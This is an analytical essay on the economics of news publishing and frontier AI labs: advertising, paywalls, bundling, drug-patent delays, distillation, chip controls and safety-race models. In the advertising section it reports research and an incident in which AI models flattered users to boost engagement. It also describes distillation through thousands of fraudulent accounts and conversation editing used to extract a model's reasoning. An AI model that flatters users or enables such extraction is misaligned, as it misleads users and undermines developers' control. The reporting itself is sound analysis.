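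### What advertisers paid for

In 2000, American newspapers took in about $50 billion from advertisers and about $10 billion from readers. Classified ads, the short notices for jobs, cars and homes, supplied about 40 percent of the advertising money. Most of the rest came from display ads, the larger ads that shops and brands bought.

Suppose that printing and delivering a paper costs $200 a year per reader. The reader pays $150, and advertisers pay $400 to reach her. With 50,000 readers, the paper has $17.5 million a year left for journalists and profit. If a rival copies its stories and a tenth of the readers leave, the paper loses $1.75 million a year. If the classified ads move to a free website, it loses $8 million a year, even if every reader stays.

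Newspapers lost classified ads to Craigslist, which carried no news, and to job and car sites. They lost display ads to search engines and social networks. Adjusted for inflation, print advertising revenue had dropped to its 1950 level by 2011 (FIRSTonline's *United States, newspaper advertising returns to 1950 values*). Newspapers' advertising revenue fell to $20 billion by 2019, according to Columbia Business School.

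Athey, Calvano and Gans, in *The Impact of the Internet on Advertising Markets for News Media*, suggest another reason why display ads lost value. A newspaper that was the only one in a household could charge advertisers a high price to reach that household. Online readers visit several news sites, so an advertiser can reach the same person through any of them, and may pay several times to show her the same ad. The paper's model is theoretical, so it explains how readers' switching between sites could lower ad prices but not how much of the fall it caused.

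### After Craigslist arrived

Craigslist opened its local sites at different times in different places, which let economists separate its effect from the internet's other effects. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2013) compared newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that relied on them less, before and after Craigslist entered their areas. The more reliant newspapers cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent more than the others. Their subscription prices rose by 3.3 percent, their circulation fell by 4.4 percent and their display ad rates fell by 3.1 percent, according to a summary by NYU Stern, Seamans's business school.

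A newspaper might raise its subscription price after losing advertisers. In the example above, losing the reader over a price increase cost the paper $350 a year while she brought in $400 of advertising. Without the classified ads, losing her costs $190, so the paper has less reason to keep its price low.

According to an article in *The Nation* that NYU Stern reproduced, newspapers lost $5 billion to Craigslist between 2000 and 2007. Advertisers spent well over $40 billion a year in newspapers over that period, so the loss was only about 1 percent of what they spent. Newspaper ad revenue fell most steeply later, with the recession and the growth of Google and Facebook.

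Classified ads used to pay for political reporting that benefited even people who never bought the paper. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin studied how papers responded to losing ad revenue as Craigslist spread across American counties from 1995 to 2009. The papers cut newsroom and management staff, and disproportionately cut editors who covered politics. They printed less political news and lost readers, who did not make up for it by reading more news online or elsewhere. Voters in the affected places became more partisan and more willing to support ideologically extreme candidates.

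An older case supports the link between advertising and journalism. France introduced television advertising in 1968, which took more money from national newspapers than from local ones. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, compared the two groups between 1960 and 1974. After the change, the national papers produced less journalism and charged subscribers less, and their readers became less educated and less affluent. Other events that hurt only national papers after 1968, a turbulent time in French politics, could also explain these differences. But the American pattern is similar, with the average number of journalists at a newspaper falling from 30 in 2001 to 23.5 in 2015.

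Losing advertising can push newspaper subscription prices either way. For example, they fell in France and rose after Craigslist. A newspaper that loses advertising has a reason to charge readers more, but readers will pay less for a newspaper with less in it.

### How much of the news is copied

Copying was nevertheless very common. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected what French news outlets published online in 2013. Their software grouped articles about the same event, found which outlet had the story first, and traced passages that others had copied word for word. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of stories in under four minutes. A lead that short is worth almost nothing by Winter's formula for the value of lead time.

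The 2017 draft of *The Production of Information in an Online World* estimated that 32.6 percent of the content was original and that this third drew 57.8 percent of the audience. Original content would have drawn about 33 percent if readers had not cared where they read a story, and 100 percent if they had read only originals. Readers' preference for the original source therefore closed 25 of the 67 points between those figures, in line with the draft's conclusion that reputation solves about 40 percent of the copying problem.

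That figure is rough because the economists knew each outlet's total daily audience but not how many people read each article. They used Facebook shares to divide up the audience, and people share articles they have not read. Some of the copying was also lawful, since outlets pay news agencies for text to reprint. The published version keeps the four-minute finding but says only that original producers tend to get more viewers.

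Reputation attracted readers to news publishers as it attracts buyers to branded medicines, but publishers gained attention instead of sales, and that attention was worth less every year as ad prices fell. To earn more from loyal readers, publishers had to start charging them.

### Paywalls and the New York Times

Most publishers first put their articles online free, hoping to support themselves through advertising as commercial television did. The Italian publisher Egea calls this their "original sin", because it taught readers to expect free news. The Wall Street Journal was one of the few exceptions.

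The New York Times began charging online readers in 2011 with a metered paywall, which let everyone read 20 articles a month for free. The meter sorts readers by how much they read. Someone who arrives from a search engine twice a month would never subscribe, so the paper lets her read for free and shows her ads, while someone who reads it every morning reaches the limit within days and is likely to pay.

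By September 2026 The New York Times had 13.76 million subscribers, 13.22 million of them digital-only (Owen (2026), *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). Its third-quarter revenue was $768.5 million (Katz (2026), *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). Subscriptions brought in 71 percent of that and advertising 19 percent (based on figures in Abu-Fadel (2026), *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter*), nearly the reverse of the old newspaper business. Adjusted operating profit, which leaves out depreciation and some other costs, rose to $149.6 million from $131.4 million a year earlier (Press.pl (2026), *The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów*).

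Many New York Times subscribers are not paying for news alone. The company also sells games such as Wordle, recipes, product reviews and the sports site The Athletic. In September 2025, about 6.27 million digital subscribers had a bundle or several products, 3.92 million had one product other than news, and 1.56 million had just the news, according to PPC Land's *New York Times adds 460,000 subscribers in Q3 2025 earnings*. Rivals who can rewrite a news story in minutes cannot take over a daily puzzle that millions of people share with their friends.

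### Why a bundle can earn more

Suppose two readers would pay the following amounts each month, and that serving them costs nothing.

| | News | Games | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $12 | $4 | $16 |
| Ben | $5 | $11 | $16 |

If the publisher sells news and games separately, it earns the most by charging $12 for news, which only Ana buys, and $11 for games, which only Ben buys. Charging $5 for news would attract both readers but bring in just $10. Separate sales earn $23 in total, while a $16 bundle attracts both readers and earns $32.

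The gain comes from the difference in their tastes. If Ana valued both products more than Ben did, at $12 and $11 against his $5 and $4, the bundle would earn at most $23, the same as selling the products separately.

Bundling also becomes less profitable than separate sales if each product is expensive to supply. Suppose it costs $5 a month to supply one product to one reader. Separate sales now earn $13 and the bundle earns $12, because the publisher spends $5 supplying Ana with games that she values at $4. This is rarely a problem for news, where serving another reader costs almost nothing, but it matters for AI models because every answer uses computing power.

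### Papers that could not follow

Subscriptions favour large publishers, which can spread the cost of a newsroom over more readers. Suppose a newsroom of 24 journalists costs $2.4 million a year and each digital subscription brings in $120 a year, about what the New York Times earns per digital subscriber. A local paper would need 20,000 subscribers to pay for that newsroom. In a county with 40,000 households, that is half of them. The New York Times could pay for the same newsroom with 18 cents a year from each subscriber.

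In 2009, 105 American newspapers closed, and by 2025 the country had lost more than a third of the papers it had in 2005. Successful paywalls mostly belong to papers with a national or international audience. The Spanish daily El País, for example, went from no digital subscribers to 442,000 in six years (Tobitt, 2026, *El Pais has gone from zero to 442,000 digital subs*).

Search engines and chatbots now use AI to copy the substance of articles into summaries, so many readers get the facts without visiting the publisher. In Pew Research Center data from March 2025, Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when they saw an AI summary and 15 percent when they did not. Summaries tend to appear for questions with short answers, so they probably did not cause the whole difference. Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-review site, earns commissions when readers buy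 what it recommends, and Owen reports that it is looking for other income as its search traffic falls. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* (2026) found that large publishers' revenue was still growing but that they expected a slowdown as traffic declined.

Some publishers sell AI companies the right to use their work. In 2024 News Corp signed a five-year deal with OpenAI that its own Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, less than 1 percent of the paper's revenue. The Times is also suing OpenAI, and has spent $36.7 million on lawsuits over generative AI since it began reporting the cost in 2024. Licensing helps publishers with large archives and lawyers, which small papers mostly lack.

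### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. A model infers what the user wants from the conversation, and an auction among advertisers picks the ad (Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Ads appear separately from the answer, with a "sponsored" label.

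OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the November shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though the last figure may only reflect a holiday peak. More than 100,000 advertisers were using ChatGPT ads by October, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining about poor results days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate.

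ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even the highest rate is less than $3 a year per user. Meta earned about $48 in advertising per daily user in 2024. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads are still a small part of its income, but they have a lot of room to grow.

Advertising revenue might also hold up better than token sales if models become commodities, because a free model cannot undercut a service that is already free. Another company could host an equally good open-weight model and show fewer ads, but it would need to persuade people to change their habits. If people did spread their questions over several assistants, Athey and colleagues' argument suggests that each could charge advertisers less.

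### What advertising rewards

How a user pays determines what a longer conversation is worth to the lab. A customer who pays by the token pays more with every message. A subscriber on a flat fee uses more of the lab's computing with every message, though she may be less likely to cancel if she uses the product a lot. With ads, each message gives the lab another chance to show one. If ad revenue rose in proportion to use, a change that made people chat 5 percent more would add $150 million a year at the rate after Cyber Monday.

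Flattery is one way to get that increase. Cheng et al.'s *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. A lab that tuned its model to bring users back could therefore unintentionally make it worse for them.

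Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025. OpenAI said it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, later reported that users in the company's tests had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version. ChatGPT had no ads then, so subscriptions and competition for users can produce the problem without them. Ads give a company another reason to tolerate it, because they bring in revenue from users who will never pay.

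OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, and not to let ads influence answers (MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*). The search-like format makes the first promise easier to keep, because search ads earn money when somebody is about to buy something. Ten minutes spent planning a kitchen renovation may therefore be worth more than a whole night of chatting for company. When it announced the ads, OpenAI also said they would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics. The second promise is harder to secure, because users cannot check whether an answer leans slightly towards an advertiser's product. In Klein and Leffler's analysis, only a substantial future margin can secure a promise of this kind, and a free user worth $3 a year provides little margin.

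Advertisers can also punish a lab for a scandal. In 2017 AT&T and other large companies pulled their ads from YouTube because some appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube responded by tightening the rules on which videos could carry ads, which protected the advertisers but left many of the videos online. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook over its handling of hate speech, yet its advertising revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers who stayed. If ChatGPT's advertisers become as numerous and small, a boycott would cost OpenAI little.

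Advertising also rewards reach, and as a lab gains users, rare failures affect more people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people. Age checks and bans cost an ad-funded lab money because they shrink the audience it can sell to advertisers.

Advertising helps safety in one respect. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove the ads, so a lab that depends on ad revenue has to keep its model on its own servers, where it controls how people use it.

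### Subscriptions and bundles at the labs

When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, its paid plans cost $8, $20 and $200 a month, and the only paid plan with ads was the $8 one, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day (OpenAI). Like a newspaper's metered paywall, this system charges frequent users and earns something from the rest.

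A subscriber on the $20 plan brings in $240 a year, at least 80 times as much as the average user brings in from ads. Losing a subscriber therefore costs much more, which gives a lab funded by subscriptions a stronger reason to avoid the failures that make people cancel. The lab also has to keep improving its product. When the New York Times reported slower subscriber growth in August 2026, its shares fell more than 8 percent before the market opened (Reuters' *New York Times posts slower digital subscriber growth, shares slump* (2026)), although its digital advertising had grown 20.7 percent. Investors who watch a lab's subscriber count as closely will dislike anything that slows its growth, including a delayed release.

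AI companies also sell bundles. The $20 ChatGPT plan includes chat, image generation and a coding agent. Google has sold its better Gemini models together with cloud storage since 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to consumer Office subscriptions and raised the price by $3 a month. Because answers cost money to produce, these bundles work best when most buyers use only part of them, and sellers cap the heaviest users' usage.

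Bundling can limit the revenue a firm loses after a safety failure. A customer who distrusts Copilot may keep paying for Office because she needs Word, just as a reader annoyed by the news pages may keep subscribing for the crossword. Microsoft then loses at most the $3, and only if she moves to a cheaper plan without AI. As with switching costs, a failure bad enough to make her cancel Office would cost Microsoft the whole subscription.

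Neither subscribers nor advertisers have much reason to pay for work that protects strangers. Research on loss of control of AI resembles political reporting at a local paper because both also benefit people who never buy the product. When newspapers lost their classified ad revenue, they cut political editors disproportionately, and a lab that lost its margin on model output would face a similar choice about what to cut.

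## Delaying copies and staying ahead of them

French news sites often had only minutes before others copied their stories, while AbbVie sold its arthritis drug Humira in the United States for twenty years before anyone sold a copy there. A firm can delay copies, or it can release a better product that others then need time to copy. Drug companies do both, and frontier labs are trying to do the same.

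### How Humira stayed ahead

Humira is a biological drug, made by living cells, so its copies are close but not identical. The American patent on its active ingredient expired at the end of 2016. The FDA had approved the biotechnology company Amgen's copy that September, but Amgen did not sell it in the United States until 31 January 2023.

AbbVie's other patents explain the gap. A federal appeals court counted 132 of them, covering ways of making the drug, formulating it and treating particular diseases with it. A copier has to avoid or defeat every patent it would infringe, so many weak patents can protect a drug as well as one strong one. If a copier would infringe 20 patents, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being struck down in court, the chance that all 20 fall is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Amgen and the other copiers settled, and AbbVie let them sell in Europe from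 October 2018 and in the United States from 2023 in return for royalties.

| Year | Humira revenue, United States | Humira revenue, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $13.7bn | $6.3bn |
| 2020 | $16.1bn | $3.7bn |
| 2022 | $18.6bn | $2.6bn |
| 2023 | $12.2bn | $2.2bn |
| 2024 | $7.1bn | $1.9bn |

From 2019 to 2022, AbbVie sold $67 billion of Humira in the United States, while Europeans could already buy copies. American buyers, including the city of Baltimore, sued over the patents and the settlements. They lost in 2022, when an appeals court held that owning many patents does not by itself break competition law.

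AbbVie also used the time to prepare successors to Humira. In 2019 the FDA approved Skyrizi and Rinvoq, which treat many of the same diseases. Their combined sales rose from $7.7 billion in 2022 to $17.7 billion in 2024, nearly twice Humira's sales that year.

### Paying copiers to wait

Some drug companies have paid generic makers to delay selling their copies. Suppose a brand earns $100 million a month without competition. Once a generic arrives, the brand earns $40 million, the generic maker earns $20 million, and buyers save the other $40 million. Each month of delay is worth that $40 million to the two companies together. If the brand pays the generic maker $30 million a month to wait, both companies are better off, and patients or their insurers bear the cost. American law makes such deals easier. The first generic maker to challenge a patent can win 180 days in which the FDA approves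 no later challenger, so paying that one company may delay all the others.

The US Supreme Court considered these payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay had settled patent suits against three generic makers over its testosterone gel, AndroGel. The generic makers agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay them. Actavis alone was to receive an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for other services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Court ruled that such payments can break competition law and that judges must weigh each case. It reasoned that a large unexplained payment suggests the owner doubts its own patent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, counted 40 potential deals of this kind in fiscal year 2012 and 21 in 2014.

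A brand can also undercut its challenger with an authorised generic. The FTC found in 2011 that this cut the first generic maker's revenue by 40 to 52 percent during its 180 days of exclusivity. This competition makes challenging patents less rewarding, and a brand's promise not to launch an authorised generic can serve as a hidden payment to the challenger.

Switching patients to a successor drug protects sales because pharmacists may substitute a generic only for a drug of the same form and dose. In 2014 the owner of Namenda, a twice-daily Alzheimer's drug, planned to withdraw it months before generics were due, leaving only a new once-daily version with patents until 2029. The company had expected about 30 percent of patients to switch voluntarily. New York State sued, and a court ordered the company to keep selling the old pills.

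Labs have no patent that would stop a rival from training a model with the same abilities, so layered patents and paid delays have no close equivalent in AI. Authorised generics and successor drugs do. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, which compete with outside copies much as an authorised generic competes with other generics. Each new model plays the role of a successor drug, except that customers can switch to it without a prescription.

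### Suing the copiers

Record companies had clear legal rights, and in September 2003 their American trade association began enforcing them against ordinary listeners by suing 261 people. By the time it stopped filing new cases in 2008, it had sued or threatened about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

The lawsuits seemed to reduce downloading sharply at first. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent that winter, though people may have become less willing to admit it. A group led by the business researcher Sudip Bhattacharjee avoided that problem by tracking more than 2,000 file sharers online. Sharing fell after the lawsuits, but a lot of music remained available, because a song stays on a network as long as some people keep offering it.

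Sweden offers a cleaner test. In April 2009 a new law made it easier to identify file sharers. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that internet traffic fell 16 percent and music sales rose 36 percent over the next six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law, which suggests that a longer delay would have required continuous enforcement.

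### Keeping rivals from learning from a model

A lab that wants to stop distillation has fewer people to pursue than the record companies had, but its main legal tool is its own terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary customer. At about $40,000 per million answers, the exchanges would have cost about $640,000.

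Anthropic then turned to technical barriers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes changes in October that stop users from editing a conversation's history, which can be used to draw out the model's reasoning. The US government had done less by then, and had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts what American firms may supply to named foreign organisations.

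American companies disagree about whether distillation is wrong. The US Trade Representative regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. But an industry letter of July 2026, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development*, calls distillation a widely used technique and warns policymakers against confusing it with misappropriation. The letter was eventually signed by 235 companies, including OpenAI, which has itself warned against distillation.

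Export controls on chips slow rivals whether or not they copy. In November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of AI chips to data centres owned by third parties in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). The rule targets computing that Chinese developers rent abroad. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12. The change would therefore add about three months to a closed lab's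 average lead over that developer.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both the chip rules and the labs' blocks on distillation. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and the two also interact. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that learns from a stronger model needs less computing power of its own.

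### Whether safety policy protects the business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed these measures in a company statement in late July 2026, when Washington was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

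His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights, and use it for military dominance or repression. He worries less about the misuse of powerful models in cyber or biological attacks, but thinks open weights could be riskier there because their developers lose control of them. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

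Critics thought Anthropic was defending its prices. It was the only leading American lab that had not signed the industry letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of trying to "kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley said open weights compete with its corporate strategy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The article adds that Anthropic had a commercial grievance, since the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling its Fable model to build Kimi K3. When government export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company objected that similar abilities were widely available elsewhere. The article treats this as awkward for Anthropic, because defenders of open weights say the same about their models.

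Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American labs from competition but insisted this had never been his goal (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). Outsiders can't check his motive, but they can compare how each proposal would affect Anthropic. Chip controls and action on distillation burden Anthropic little and lengthen its lead, so the critics' suspicion of them is reasonable, even if the security argument is also right. Mandatory testing requires Anthropic to spend money and time too. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill requiring independent tests every six months, with penalties for noncompliance, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

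Azoulay and colleagues argued that even a rule that binds every firm can favour the largest ones. A $5 million test would cost Anthropic 0.03 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would cost a start-up with quarterly sales of $10 million half of its revenue. The proposals that Amodei welcomed exempt less capable models, which removes the problem for most start-ups. The problem remains for a developer that gives away a model close to the frontier and earns nothing from it directly.

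### Selling only to vetted customers

A lab can also limit who gets a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its strongest cyber models so they can find and fix security flaws. A distiller cannot easily open thousands of false accounts when the lab approves each customer, so restricted release protects its lead as well as the public. The lab gives up most of the sales while access is restricted.

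Delaying copies helps defenders only if they can use the extra time. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start for vetted defenders can therefore shrink as soon as they publish their fixes.

Staying off the market can also help rivals. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, though some of that rise must reflect the quality of the new model.

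### What two months of testing costs

Suppose a lab has a finished model that will earn $500 million a month above the cost of serving customers until a copy removes that margin. The copy would arrive four months after the model's earliest possible release date, which is about the average lag that Epoch AI measured in May. If the lab releases the model immediately, it earns $2 billion. The lab is considering two more months of testing.

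If its rivals progress independently, with their own research and chips, the copy still arrives on the same date. The lab is the only seller for two months instead of four and earns $1 billion, so testing costs it half the value of its lead.

If the rivals make their copy from the released model's answers, they cannot start until the lab releases it. The lab still has four months, which begin two months later. It earns the same $2 billion, but the wait costs it about $32 million at an interest rate of 10 percent a year.

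Real rivals do some of both. Let L be the lag in months, D the time the lab waits, and d the share of that wait that also holds up the copy. The lab then has the market to itself for

L − (1 − d)D

months. With d at one half, the window is three months and the model earns $1.5 billion. The example exaggerates the loss somewhat, since a lab goes on selling its previous model during the tests. It also leaves out other frontier labs, which don't need to copy anybody. A lab that is two months ahead of its closest competitor would lose its whole lead over that competitor by waiting two months.

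Blocking distillation makes this problem worse in one respect. Suppose a block lengthens the lag from four months to six but forces rivals to work independently, so d falls to zero. The lab then earns $3 billion if it releases at once, but two months of testing cost it $1 billion instead of $32 million.

Drug companies face the same trade-off, but the law reduces it. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so clinical trials use up part of it. Since 1984, American companies have been able to recover half of the time spent on trials and all of the time the FDA spends on its review, up to five years. The FDA also may not approve a copy of a new biological drug until 12 years after it approved the original, so longer trials do not shorten that period. AI labs have no comparable protection for the time they spend on testing.

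A waiting period that applied to every lab would have some of the same effect. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated slowing would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He added that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why labs might cut testing short even when they fear a disaster. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

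A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the chance of avoiding disaster, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking therefore pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can raise safety only to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is half as great, the chance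 falls to 40 percent.

Setting μ at 1 in the paper's formulas gives the overall chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages have no value as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure e or μ. The direction of the changes is more informative. Enmity always raises the risk, and extra teams usually do. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest. It is safest because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

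The model's result that safety depends on Δ, the size of the lead, is relevant to a lab whose lead is shrinking because copies arrive sooner. But the model overstates the pressure to hurry because it has a single finish line and one winner, whereas a lab that releases an AI model late can still sell it and compete again with the next. It also assumes that a disaster takes everything from every team. A real firm usually loses much less than that when it harms outsiders, so the model understates the temptation to neglect safety.

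Firms may deploy early even if a disaster would hurt all of them. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they do so however large the catastrophe would be, because a firm that holds back while a rival takes the risk is exposed to the same disaster and gives up the prize.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other over time, unlike those in the 2013 model. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop, and further improvement raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm compares the proportional gain in profit from going a little further with the added chance of disaster. If another month would raise its profits permanently by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, it continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers to stop if its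 rival stops too.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though competition may lead them to go further than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep racing until the disaster happens. They may also do so, however good their information, if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Faster detection can also be harmful when trust is moderate, because a firm may then prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop.

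The two papers reach different conclusions about information because they concern different facts. In the earlier model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, which encourages them to hurry, while in the later one they learn whether their rivals have stopped, which makes it safer to stop as well. A lab could in principle let inspectors confirm that it has paused without revealing what its models can do. In his September essay, Amodei proposed something close to this, with outside evaluators working inside each lab, and committed Anthropic to accepting them.

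### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put a small version of waiting into practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation and listed steps the company was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

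Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In the worked example, six weeks would be about a third of a four-month window if rivals progressed independently.

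The delay does much less to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits, so later models can recover most of the lost time. The delay was mainly for security work, which the estimate does not measure, and six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

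Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later ones. Lifland's group expects that following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the Lifland group's forecasting model, so the two results are not independent evidence. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

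Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a different complaint to Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns. He wanted predictable pacing that others could verify across all the leading labs, which is close to the condition under which Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop.

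Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise suggests that shareholders did not expect a six-week delay to end Anthropic's lead. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, particularly because the essay announcing the delay also proposed rules that would bind competitors.

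Amodei argues that careful behaviour spreads through a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab leading this race also speeds up the race towards more powerful AI. Amodei has a stake in this recruiting story, but the incentive it describes does not depend on profit margins, because skilled researchers are scarce even when model weights are freely available.

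### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Competition can also loosen safeguards that labs have already adopted. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the safety frameworks that 13 AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured a model's risk partly against what other companies' models already made possible.

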